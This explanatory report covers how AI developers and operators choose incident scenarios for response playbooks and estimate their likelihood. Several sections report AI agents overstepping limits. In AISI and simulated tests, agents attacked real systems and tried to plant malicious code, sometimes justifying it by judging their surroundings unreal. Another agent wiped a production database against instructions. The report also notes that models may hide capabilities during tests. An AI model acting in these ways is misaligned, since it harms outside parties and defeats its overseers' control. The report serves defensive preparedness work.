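# Choosing which AI incident scenarios to prepare response playbooks for

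## What a response playbook is and why developers must choose

An AI incident response playbook is a document that sets out in advance how an organisation's staff will handle one kind of problem with an AI system. It lists the signs that should start the response, who may make each decision, and the steps to take, in order. Security teams already keep playbooks for ransomware and other attacks. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, describes a playbook as a repeatable guide for chaotic situations that makes technical work more accurate and helps teams coordinate. AI developers (organisations that train models) and operators (organisations that run AI systems in their own work or products, whether or not they trained them) need playbooks too, but they cannot write and rehearse one for everything that might go wrong, so they have to choose. If they choose badly, they use scarce time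 on a document nobody needs and then have to improvise when something else happens.

### Incidents, near misses and scenarios

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, is compromised by an attacker, or acts outside the limits its operator set. In *AI Incident Management*, a talk at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed sorting incidents by the AI's role. The AI is the object when an attacker steals a model, poisons its training data, or hides hostile instructions in text the model will read (prompt injection). It is the subject when its misuse or malfunction causes harm, such as when a model helps somebody build a bioweapon or encourages a user's delusions.

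The older definition of an incident, used in US law and in NIST's general response guide, suits attacks on AI better than harm by AI. It centres on threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information "without lawful authority", but an AI agent (a system that acts by itself in pursuit of a goal) may have valid credentials and full permission to use them. Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the definition does not fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). They are partly right, but the definition also covers violations of security and acceptable-use policies, and an agent that oversteps its task may well commit one.

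In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) named the missing case. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the operator's limits, whether those limits set the scope of the task or keep people in charge. The limits may be implicit, and the event counts even if it affects no outsiders. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which a recent executive order requires federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. This report shortens the term to "control incident".

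An ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a system or its information, whereas a control incident originates from the AI system itself. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers unprompted. But a control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include agents that move physical machinery, contact outsiders or carry out financial transactions without authorisation.

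If an attacker plants instructions in a web page and an agent follows them, the agencies do not count the agent's action as "uninstructed", and so do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga objected, in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, that this leaves a blind spot for the companies affected. The objection matters more for reporting rules than for playbooks. An operator whose agent has wired money to a stranger must stop the agent whether or not somebody planted instructions. If somebody did, the team then looks for the attacker; otherwise it has to find out why the model acted as it did and whether other copies will do the same. An organisation can prepare for both cases, regardless of how the agencies classify them.

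A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but could foreseeably have done so. The agencies define a control near miss in much the same way and note that such events may reveal gaps in an operator's controls, which makes near misses a good source of scenarios. A scenario describes a course of events in enough detail to say who would have to do what. "An agent misbehaves" is too vague. "An agent that tests software overnight finds a forgotten password and starts copying a customer's database, with one engineer on call" is specific enough, because a planner can ask whether that engineer may cut the agent off without first waking a manager.

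### The general plan and the playbook

An incident response plan sets roles, authority and escalation for all incidents. A response playbook sets out the steps, triggers and decision rights prepared for one scenario or family of scenarios. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early framework for AI developers, shows how the two fit together. It borrows from cybersecurity practice to work out how a developer could restrict a model after release, with tools ranging from blocking individual users, through capping use and removing features, to shutting the model down entirely.

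They wanted the response plan to name the response team (engineers, lawyers, communications staff, outside experts), each member's responsibilities, who may order a restriction, and which risks warrant one. They also outlined a short playbook for one risk, that a model might make biological weapons easier to design. The trigger would be demonstrable evidence that somebody had used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless agent by the same methods. The company would then call an emergency meeting, keep the model available only to safety-critical users, and move everyone else back to the previous generation until it had fixed the problem.

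When no playbook fits an incident, an organisation falls back on its general response plan and improvisation. O'Brien and colleagues recommended that staff also train for risks nobody has yet identified, using general severity thresholds, temporary measures for use during an investigation, and points at which to escalate. The benefit of a playbook for a given scenario is therefore how much it would improve the response compared with the general plan and improvisation alone.

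One of the paper's fictional cases follows a playbook in use. Company A has sold access to its Model A safely for a long time. In response to user feedback, it raises its hourly limit on prompts. Some users have been building agents modelled on Auto-GPT, an early program that let a language model prompt itself in a loop. The old limit stopped these agents several minutes into each hour, but now they run properly, and start-ups package them for ordinary customers. Journalists then discover that opposition forces have used Model A agents in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. A second network of agents is using cyberattacks and targeted phishing to seek trade secrets about US computer chips, and nobody knows who is directing it.

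Company A's security operations centre, the team that watches for threats, learns of this from the press. Its manager alerts the chief information security officer and calls an emergency meeting. The company already has a playbook for scenarios in which users extend a deployed model's abilities and dangerous new uses follow. The team brings back the cap on prompts for everyone except safety-critical customers on an existing list, such as emergency services. It notifies customers, contacts safety-critical customers missing from the list to discuss backup systems, and informs CISA and industry partners. The company takes several months to identify the culprits, tighten its controls and lift the cap.

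A competent team would probably have thought of restoring the cap without a playbook, but the exemption is harder to improvise. Somebody has to work out beforehand which customers' loss of access would endanger lives. A team that starts this work in the emergency meeting risks either cutting off an ambulance service or leaving the agents running while it deliberates.

Nor would the same exemption suit every emergency. In the paper's other case, somebody leaks the weights of a powerful model, and its users employ it to write prompt injections that get past the filters on Company C's Model C, which begins to give out dangerous information, including a process for making airborne rabies. Company C considers keeping access open for its approved customers. It decides against this, because attackers with such a model could hack into those customers' accounts, and it removes Model C for everyone.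 The exemption that protects people in the first case would have left a door open in the second. A general plan can say who takes the decision, but only work on the particular scenario shows which decision is likely to be right. (The authors invented both cases, so they illustrate how a playbook works and are no evidence that one improves the outcome.)

The paper now seems dated. It covers models that a developer has released and still controls through an online interface, and what customers might do with them. The October 2026 guidance is mainly for organisations that train and evaluate agents, and it came after several laboratories had disclosed unauthorised actions by agents in their own training and tests. The older paper recommends that staff train for "high-likelihood and/or high-consequence events", but its section on preparation has no procedure for selecting them. The "and/or" includes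 both frequent nuisances and remote catastrophes, so a developer who applied it literally would still have far too long a list.

### Where the choice falls in the response cycle

NIST, NSA and CISA divide the work into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. O'Brien and colleagues used four stages, based on a 2012 NIST guide. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, replaced that guide in 2025. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, uses six stages. All of them put the work in much the same order.

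To prepare, an organisation restricts what its agents can reach, works out what might go wrong, and writes and drills its responses. To detect incidents, it monitors the agents and separates real incidents from false alarms. To respond, staff preserve evidence, shut down the offending activity and pause similar agents. Before restarting anything, they check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did, as a lawyers' summary in the National Law Review describes. Throughout, the organisation reports to affected parties, to government and, where required, to the public.

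Planners choose scenarios during preparation, after listing the possible threats and before anyone drafts a playbook. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers derive triggers from their threat models and then monitor for them, so a scenario that planners drop may also go unmonitored. Planners also revisit the choice, since each incident or near miss changes what they know. The US agencies say that, as a related part of preparation, organisations should have a policy that lays out "intended responses to defined scenarios", with infrastructure to enforce it automatically. That infrastructure may include an automatic stop, which is authorised in advance and halts or isolates a system without waiting for a human decision. The recommendation names no scenarios, so each organisation has to define its own.

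Whether the traditional response cycle suits AI at all is an open question. NIST held a workshop on the subject in May 2026 with more than 400 participants and published the findings in November, as NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* quotes a warning in the findings that response cycles built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when teams apply them to AI. This warning is a judgement from the workshop, not a trial result. NIST takes it seriously enough to plan an update of its general guide, and is considering a separate part on misuse and malfunction.

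### Why nobody can prepare for everything

Staff time is the first limit on how many playbooks a developer can prepare. A playbook for a serious AI incident needs the engineers who know the model, the security staff who would contain the incident, a lawyer, and somebody with the authority to switch off a product. These few people have other jobs, and each additional playbook takes more of their time. The IAPP advises organisations to spend their oversight resources, which it says are always limited, on the models that matter most.

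Rehearsing a playbook adds to the work of preparing it. The usual form is a tabletop exercise, in which the people responsible talk through a scenario without touching live systems. Hurley, in *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, asked which incidents deserve a full exercise and warned that the wrong scenario can waste a lot of stakeholders' time. Brian Donohue, a security researcher he interviewed, said that most people who go wrong run an exercise without a clear aim, just because they heard it was a good idea.

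Limited evidence suggests that writing more playbooks does not make up for skipping rehearsals. After helping a US federal agency through a security breach, CISA concluded that the agency had been slow to fix known vulnerabilities, had never tested or exercised its response plan, and had not reviewed its security alerts continuously. Because all three problems were present, nobody can say how much of the damage the untested plan caused. Still, people who have never tried a procedure may not discover its flaws, such as a required password that nobody has, until an emergency.

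Playbooks also become outdated. Robert Saul, who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, wrote in an abstract in the workshop programme from NIST (2026) that organisations are deploying AI systems faster than they update their response plans. The abstract gives no figures, and his company sells cloud services to such organisations, but plans can easily fall behind when a new model behaves differently from the last one, an agent gains access to another tool, or the engineer who held the shutdown rights changes teams. The timeline in Nelson (2026), *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, shows thirteen years between the 2012 and 2025 editions of NIST's general guide. General principles may last that long, but a playbook that directs staff to a particular switch may be outdated by the next release, and an organisation with more playbooks has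 more to check each time.

Developers can ease the problem by writing playbooks for families of scenarios, as Company A did. Broader families require fewer documents, but the steps become vaguer, until the playbook largely repeats the general plan. Developers can also start very small. In his workshop slides, Saul (2026) asked teams to build one containment decision tree before an incident, to establish what they can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing. That is a sensible minimum, but teams must still choose which system and which failure the tree should cover.

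### Four criteria

Four criteria can guide the choice as a working framework. The first two are close to the likelihood and consequence that O'Brien and colleagues had in mind. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* gives eight criteria for judging whether an incident warrants international escalation, which is a related but different question from where an organisation should spend its planning time.

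- Likelihood (p) is the probability that the scenario occurs within the planning period, usually a year.
- Criticality of preparation (D) is the loss that a prepared response would avoid compared with an improvised one, so a disaster that no response could soften scores low.
- Planning cost (C) is the cost of writing, rehearsing and maintaining the playbook, including the value of what the staff would otherwise have done.
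- Coverage (k) is the share of D that existing procedures already deliver, which may be large where, say, the security team can already revoke any stolen password within minutes.

Planning cost and coverage depend heavily on the organisation, so two developers who face the same threat can reasonably choose different playbooks.

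## Drawing up the list of possible scenarios

Planners can apply these criteria only to scenarios that someone has thought of, so they begin with a list of candidates. The list should include scenarios that are uncomfortable to discuss, but it should be short enough to work through.

### Where the candidates come from

Threat modelling starts from a harm and works backwards to the weaknesses that would allow it. Suppose the harm is that an agent publishes a customer's private records. This could happen only if the agent can read the records, it can send data out of the company, and nobody stops it in time. A planner who checks each condition might find that the agent inherited read access from the engineer who set it up, that its internet connection is open so that it can download software, and that alerts about large transfers go to an inbox nobody reads at weekends. Together these weaknesses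 make a scenario. The team can also fix them, and if it closes the connection, it may no longer need the playbook.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, suggest looking for such weaknesses by examining the setting in which a system works, its purpose there, the tools and resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do with them. They chose these factors because researchers do not yet understand well which of a model's abilities and tendencies lead to a loss of control. They aim to cut unnecessary access, but planners can also use this review, because any risky access that a team decides to leave open is a candidate for the list.

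In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) extended the method to assess how well the US government could handle an AI emergency. For each of three threats, they wrote a plausible scenario, listed ways to detect it and respond, and looked for gaps. The threats were an AI system that escapes control after its developer uses it to speed up research, a foreign theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and users who defeat a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. In the first scenario, some of the developer's employees fear that the new system threatens national security but do not know whom to contact. Wasil and colleagues recommended a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI emergencies. A planner is much more likely to notice such a gap after trying to write down what the worried employee does next.

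Records of past incidents contain events that planners might not have imagined. Stix and colleagues mention a coding system that wiped an entire production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. Planners who relied on such an instruction as a safeguard would have left this scenario off the list. A single company sees few serious incidents, so it also needs other companies' records. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, compares shared reporting of AI incidents to the way competing aircraft manufacturers pool accident data (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). But an incident database holds only what somebody noticed and disclosed, often about models that developers have since replaced.

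A company can also record its own near misses and turn each into a scenario by removing whatever prevented the harm. If a spending cap blocked an agent's attempt to rent extra servers, the scenario is the same attempt on an account without a cap.

Model evaluations, which test what a model can do and tends to do, can reveal a danger before it appears in use. If a model finds a way out of a restricted test environment, for example, escape becomes a candidate for the list. Bengio and colleagues warn that a model may recognise that it is being tested and understate its harmful capabilities, so planners should be quicker to add a scenario after a bad result than to remove one after a good result.

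### Apollo's degrees of loss of control

Planners can also borrow from published taxonomies, which sort possible failures into types. Stix and colleagues' taxonomy deals with loss of control, which people define very differently. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report counts only cases with no clear path to regaining control. The wiped database is a loss of control under the first definition but not the second.

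Stix and colleagues therefore turned from definitions to scenarios. They searched 130 works from academia, think tanks and government agencies for detailed explanations of how an AI system could cause some outcome. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control, then dropped those whose economic cost they could not estimate, which left twelve. Four of the twelve end in human extinction, two in an engineered pandemic, two in the disruption of critical infrastructure, and one each in war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

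The team placed the twelve on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means both preventing the AI system from doing more damage and halting the process it has already started. From the result they drew three degrees of loss of control:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
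- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as with human extinction.

The boundary between the first two lies at a loss of about $1.4 billion. It comes from the *Strategic National Risk Assessment*, for which the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted the figure for inflation. Their axes are logarithmic and place a loss of x dollars at 100 × log₁₀(x) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴), so that $550 trillion, their figure for extinction, falls at 100. The $1.4 billion boundary falls at 62 and a loss of $1 million at 41. (Nobody should conclude that a $1 million incident is two-fifths as bad as extinction.)

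The degrees help planners because each calls for different preparations. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the work, argues that people who confuse the degrees will overreact to minor failures and prepare too little for serious crises. A company's own staff can usually contain a Deviation. A Bounded event may need outside help and somebody with the authority to accept a very expensive shutdown. After a Strict event there is nobody left to respond, so a playbook for one is useful only if its trigger comes much earlier.

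The taxonomy lacks some of the information needed to choose playbooks, though. It gives no likelihoods, and it sorts scenarios by outcome because most involved several cascading mechanisms that could not be consistently separated. A playbook needs a trigger, which is an early sign of a mechanism, and an engineer cannot tell what to watch from an outcome like "economic disruption". Apollo Research has since traced some of these mechanisms for one setting. Its threat map, published in June 2026, shows pathways from the use of AI in AI research to loss of control.

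Persistence is the axis that matters most to a response team, but Stix and colleagues did not measure it separately. They used the same dollar estimate for both axes because they considered the two roughly equivalent for the scenarios they plotted. That is reasonable for extinction, but for other scenarios it hides a distinction planners need, because a costly failure that a team can end within an hour requires a different plan from an equally costly one that continues for a year.

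The scenarios are also all very large. The cheapest would cost about $30 billion, some twenty times the upper limit for a Deviation, yet most of the incidents an operator will face are Deviations, including the wiped database. Requiring a cost estimate also affected the selection. The paper acknowledges that extinction may be overrepresented because its cost is easy to calculate, and it leaves out the gradual disempowerment of humanity as too uncertain. A planner can use the taxonomy to check that a list includes large failures, but will have to find the small ones in incident records and near misses.

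### How finely to divide the list

These sources soon produce too many entries. A company whose agents write software, answer customers and pay invoices might identify six reasons why an agent could misbehave, five things it might wrongly access or change, and four settings in which this might happen: training, testing, internal use and customers' use. That makes 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 combinations, and most of their playbooks would repeat one another. But a single entry for "agent misbehaves" would be too vague to plan for.

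The best way to group the entries is by the response they need. Emergency planners have long made the similar point that people have to deal with the consequences of an incident, and that many different risks have the same consequences.

Suppose an agent starts deleting live customer records. It may have misunderstood an engineer's instruction to "clean up the old entries", followed an instruction that somebody hid in a support ticket, or mistaken the real database for a test one because a colleague copied the wrong settings file. The engineer on call can't tell which of these happened and doesn't need to know yet, because the immediate response is the same. She withdraws the agent's write access, pauses other agents with the same access, and locks the backups so that nothing overwrites them. The team then restores the records and informs customers. The cause matters afterwards, when somebody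 has to rewrite the instruction, look for an attacker or correct the settings. One playbook can cover all three cases, with a few branches at the end for these fixes.

A single cause can also need two playbooks. Suppose a thief steals an administrator's password from an AI developer. If he uses it to run the company's model on its own servers, perhaps to write phishing emails, the security team can stop him by cancelling the password. But cancelling it does little once he has copied the model's weights, because he can run the model elsewhere and remove its safeguards. The developer then has to warn the government and other companies, try to get copies taken down, and prepare for attacks that the stolen model makes easier. Wasil and colleagues warn that such a theft could also significantly undermine the government's ability to respond.

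Planners can group scenarios by what the team would do before it knew the cause. Two scenarios belong in the same family if they call for similar first actions, the same person has the authority to order those actions, and the team has about the same amount of time to act. This might reduce the 120 combinations to about ten families. Planners should still record the causes under each family, because people need this information to prevent incidents and to estimate how likely each family is.

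### The objection that the next incident will not be on the list

One objection to choosing scenarios at all is that a company usually tries to prevent the ones it identifies, for example by closing an open connection or adding a missing alert. The incidents that still become serious will therefore tend to be the ones it overlooked. If so, the better a company is at threat modelling, the less often its playbooks will match what happens.

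Some AI safety researchers expect a period of six months to three years in which several developers race from AI that transforms the economy to AI far beyond human ability. During this period, governments would compete, agents would misbehave so regularly that people got used to it, and all the familiar problems would intensify at the same time. In their view, any catastrophe would come from a combination of many small failures, and nobody could know in advance which would come first. This would be harder to plan for than an overlooked scenario, because each playbook assumes that one thing has gone wrong while everything else works normally. Several incidents at once would need the same engineers and the same lawyer. The forecast rests on many assumptions about technology and politics. Even those who find it persuasive present it as the most likely form of a catastrophe, and think that AI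 development may also go very well.

Bengio and colleagues write that preparing for unknown future incidents is a main challenge for incident response, and that building resilience benefits from repeated attempts but allows few of them. But they also write that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent AI incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them. This is evidence against the sceptic, because a developer who drew up a list from published research would have had a fair chance of including those incidents. It does not show how many other incidents came as a surprise.

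Detailed scenarios can also mislead the people who write them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that recommends testing policies against detailed stories, says in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* that the biggest danger may be anchoring too much on one story, since even a forecaster's best guess may be unlikely. It adds that writers may become more confident while still confused about parts they glossed over, and may overrate an event's likelihood because they can now picture it. A company that has rehearsed one incident thoroughly could mistake the next one for a repeat.

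### The fifteen National Planning Scenarios

US emergency planners have faced the same choice between specific scenarios and general preparation. In December 2003, President George W. Bush ordered a national preparedness policy, and federal agencies developed fifteen scenarios to support it. The March 2006 version, *National Planning Scenarios*, includes twelve attacks, from a nuclear bomb in a large city to contaminated food, as well as pandemic influenza, an earthquake and a hurricane. For each scenario, the agencies estimated casualties, damage and recovery time. Planners could then work out which tasks the country would have to perform and which capabilities those tasks required.

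The agencies wanted the smallest set of credible scenarios that would show the range of responses required, and acknowledged that any such set would omit some hazards. They left out severe accidents at nuclear power plants for two reasons. Federal regulations already required thorough emergency planning at each plant (an example of the coverage criterion), and planners would learn little from such a scenario about other kinds of facility.

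On 30 March 2011, President Obama replaced Bush's policy with Presidential Policy Directive 8. This was only partly a move from scenarios to all-hazards planning, in which organisations build general capabilities for any kind of emergency. The agencies had already described the fifteen scenarios as "all-hazards" and their own method as capability-based, and the *National Response Framework* (2008) was already a guide to all-hazards response.

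The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Policy Directive 8 and the National Preparedness System* (October 2011) says the new policy built on earlier policy rather than repudiating it. Officials planned by capability both before and after the change. The main change in method was that the fifteen scenarios lost much of their role in identifying those capabilities. The new National Preparedness Goal listed 32 core capabilities, such as controlling access to critical sites. A draft mentioned a single "meta-scenario", which the final version seems to have reduced to a "no-notice, cascading incident".

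The case for relying less on scenarios was largely theoretical. The Congressional Research Service explained that general capabilities can, in theory, adapt to threats that nobody anticipated. It quoted Paul Davis, a defence analyst at RAND, who warned that planners can become fixated on particular enemies and wars and lose flexibility. *National Preparedness*, a later summary by the same agency, justifies the all-hazards approach by the variety of threats. These arguments are sensible, but they do not show that the fifteen scenarios had left anyone less prepared.

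Planners also continued to imagine particular disasters. The Strategic National Risk Assessment, which helped officials choose the capabilities, covered known threats and hazards, so general planning also began with a list. FEMA's *National Risk and Capability Assessment* explains that the federal emergency agency still assesses the effects of the most catastrophic threats and uses them to set targets. Treating casualties is a capability, for example, but nobody can decide how many hospital beds it requires without supposing some event. Likewise, an AI developer that wants to be able to move customers back to an older model has to ask how many customers it would need to move, and how quickly.

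General planning also has gaps. The research organisation CNA (2026) points out that the National Preparedness Goal contains no distinct planning scenarios for a military attack or coercion by another state, although it considers the threat current. Many general capabilities would be useful in such an attack, but without a scenario, planners may never ask which of them would fail if an enemy deliberately tried to disrupt the response.

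### General actions and a few specific playbooks

It is best to prepare general response actions and choose a few scenarios that use them. *Applying a framework for defining emergency management scenarios* describes a similar Canadian framework, which guides the selection of scenarios and complements capability-based planning. An AI developer could write and test a procedure for pausing a group of agents once, then refer to it in every playbook that needs it. If an unforeseen incident occurred, the team would still have a tested way to pause the agents.

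O'Brien and colleagues recommended general severity thresholds for unidentified risks. Staff can use these to decide when to start responding, even if they do not recognise the scenario. The thresholds work best when they refer to things staff can observe. For example, a company might require staff to pause an agent, save the logs and call a named manager if the agent changes live data without a matching request or contacts an outside system that is not on an approved list.

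The specific playbooks should then exercise as many different actions as possible. The table shows how an invented developer might compare three.

| Response action | Agent damages live data | Thief copies model weights | Users find a dangerous use for a released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause all agents with the same access | Yes | | |
| Restore data from backups | Yes | | |
| Withdraw passwords and permissions | Yes | Yes | |
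| Save logs and other evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ask hosting companies to remove copies | | Yes | |
| Warn other developers | | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the government | | Yes | Yes |
| Return customers to an older model | | | Yes |
| Keep access open for safety-critical customers | | | Yes |

Together, the three playbooks cover all nine actions. If the developer had instead written three playbooks for agents that damage three different databases, its staff would have rehearsed the same four actions three times and never the other five. The National Planning Scenarios used similar reasoning in seeking the smallest set of scenarios that showed the range of responses. It also advised organisations to consider several incidents at once, of the same type or different types. A developer can do this with little effort by rehearsing two of its playbooks on the same afternoon and seeing which people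 have roles in both.

Writing specific playbooks also forces planners to work through details that a list of actions leaves out. While the AI Futures Project was writing a scenario in which the United States and China agreed to pause AI development, its members realised that much of the technology for verifying the agreement did not exist yet, so they added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop it. Similarly, a developer might discover that its plan to return customers to an older model depends on servers it has already reassigned to the new one.

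A mixed approach still leaves gaps. General actions may make an unforeseen incident worse, for example if staff pause an agent that was helping to keep a hospital running. A specific playbook avoids this only if somebody anticipated that situation. Neither is much use against harms that build up slowly, because there may be no point at which somebody can declare that an incident has begun and start the response. The Congressional Research Service expected the 2011 policy to leave slow-onset natural hazards largely to other measures, such as land-use and environmental policy. The AI equivalents include the diffuse effects on education, employment and political radicalisation that Bengio and colleagues say researchers struggle to study.

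## Estimating how likely a scenario is

Once planners have grouped the candidate scenarios into families, they can estimate the likelihood (p) of each family from how often similar events have happened, how models behave in tests, and what experts believe. For AI systems, an estimate from any of these sources can be off by a factor of ten or more.

Planners first have to define the event whose probability they are estimating. An AI agent is much more likely to try to damage another company's software than to succeed, so if a playbook starts at the attempt, planners need to estimate the probability of an attempt.

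### From a rate per run to a yearly probability

Developers and testers usually measure how often something happens per run, where a run is one attempt by an agent at one task. The probability for a whole year also depends on how many runs there are. If the rate per run is r, a single run passes without the event with probability 1 − r, and n independent runs all do so with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The probability of at least one event is therefore

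p = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−rn)

If an event occurs in one in a million runs and there are a million runs a year, rn is 1 and p, the chance of at least one event in a year, is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The average is one event a year, but some years would have two or three, and about 37% would have none.

| Rate per run | 100,000 runs a year | 1 million runs a year | 10 million runs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
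| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Two companies that use the same model in the same way can therefore have very different values of p, so a small operator may reasonably ignore a failure that a large one should expect every year.

The same formula shows how little testers can conclude from seeing no events. If they see none in n runs, the highest plausible rate r is the one that would produce that result only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − r)ⁿ to 0.05 gives r ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 runs without an event, the true rate could still be about 3%, or 30 events in a thousand runs. To rule out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence, testers would need three million runs without an event. The rule gives an upper limit rather than a best estimate, since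 the true rate might also be zero.

### Past frequency

The obvious way to estimate r is to divide past events by past runs, but few organisations know both numbers. Anthropic could count both because it keeps transcripts of its models' work. In 2026 it looked for cases where its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. It searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests where it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August its staff came across transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, many of them from work unrelated to hacking, and found nothing else as serious.

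Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The rates differ by a factor of more than 2,500 because they describe different kinds of work. A planner assessing agents that test security with open internet access should use the rate from the narrower group, even though that group has fewer transcripts. Neither rate is much use for an agent that summarises invoices.

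The count of events is also uncertain, because Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and automated reviewers make mistakes. The company also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning. These would have missed the most serious of the four incidents, because they accepted the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated.

Most operators have no such archive and must rely on public incident databases. Reporting to these databases is voluntary, and their data are hard to combine (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). Companies have little reason to report embarrassing failures. Nobody knows what fraction of incidents reaches a database, so planners cannot scale up the counts to estimate the true total. The databases also do not record how many runs went well, so planners cannot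 calculate an incident rate from them.

Some database entries do not record incidents. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that gathers news reports about AI. Its entry *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) covers a model launch, and the entry's AI-generated text states that nobody had yet reported any harm from it. A planner who counted entries would partly be measuring press coverage, so databases are good evidence that a kind of incident can happen but poor evidence of its frequency.

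### Test results

Testers can count both events and runs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, accidentally obtained some of the best available figures. Its *Incident Report* describes a routine evaluation in July 2026, in which agents tried to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI tested seven models over 122 runs. In 10 of those runs (8.2%), an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, which a human maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

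Individual models differed widely from the average. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). The other five models had no such runs out of a combined 44, though by the rule of three their combined rate could still be as high as about 7%.

AISI had deliberately made the conditions permissive. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block hacking. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. OpenAI notes that the prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope. But AISI had not specifically told the agents to leave the rest of the internet alone, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

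AISI then studied the behaviour in simulation (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, 2026). It had a model write 100 scenarios in which an agent was stuck on a difficult security challenge and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. It ran each scenario five times, with another AI model simulating the outside world and the classifiers again switched off. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside software project in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 faced fewer scenarios, so its zero is weaker evidence. If it had completed 50 runs, for example, its true rate could still be 6%, about the same as Sol's.

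### Why neither result is a deployment rate

Both results give the chance of a harmful action when an agent has a hacking task, an apparent dead end, a route to the internet and no filter. An operator also needs to know how often those conditions occur together in its own work, which the tests don't provide. If a planner put 8.2% into the formula without that information, a company would be almost certain to have such an incident within its first 100 runs of anything, which is plainly false of ordinary use. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other contexts.

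The choice of scenarios also affects the result. Souly and colleagues had a model write the scenarios and told it which situations were likely to bring out the behaviour. This is sensible if the aim is to find and study a failure, but the resulting percentage describes situations chosen to provoke one.

Small changes in conditions can also move the rate a long way. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios in which Astra had most often gone out of scope and added one sentence to the instructions, saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. The most severe behaviour fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. An operator who borrowed the 52% and already had that sentence in its prompts would be wrong by a factor of six. (It would still be unwise to rely on the sentence, since 8% is a lot.)

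It is also unclear how well behaviour in a simulation predicts behaviour outside one. Astra often reasoned about whether its surroundings were real, and sometimes justified going ahead by saying they seemed unreal. Souly and colleagues think this may have caused some of the unsanctioned actions, in which case the simulated rate would be too high. But some runs ended before the agent finished what it was attempting, so a longer test might have produced a higher rate.

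Other tests reverse the order of the two models. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive actions in realistic browsing and office work. OpenAI has an interest in presenting its new model as safer, but the findings could all be correct because they concern different situations. A planner should therefore look for the test that most resembles the scenario rather than ask which model is riskier in general.

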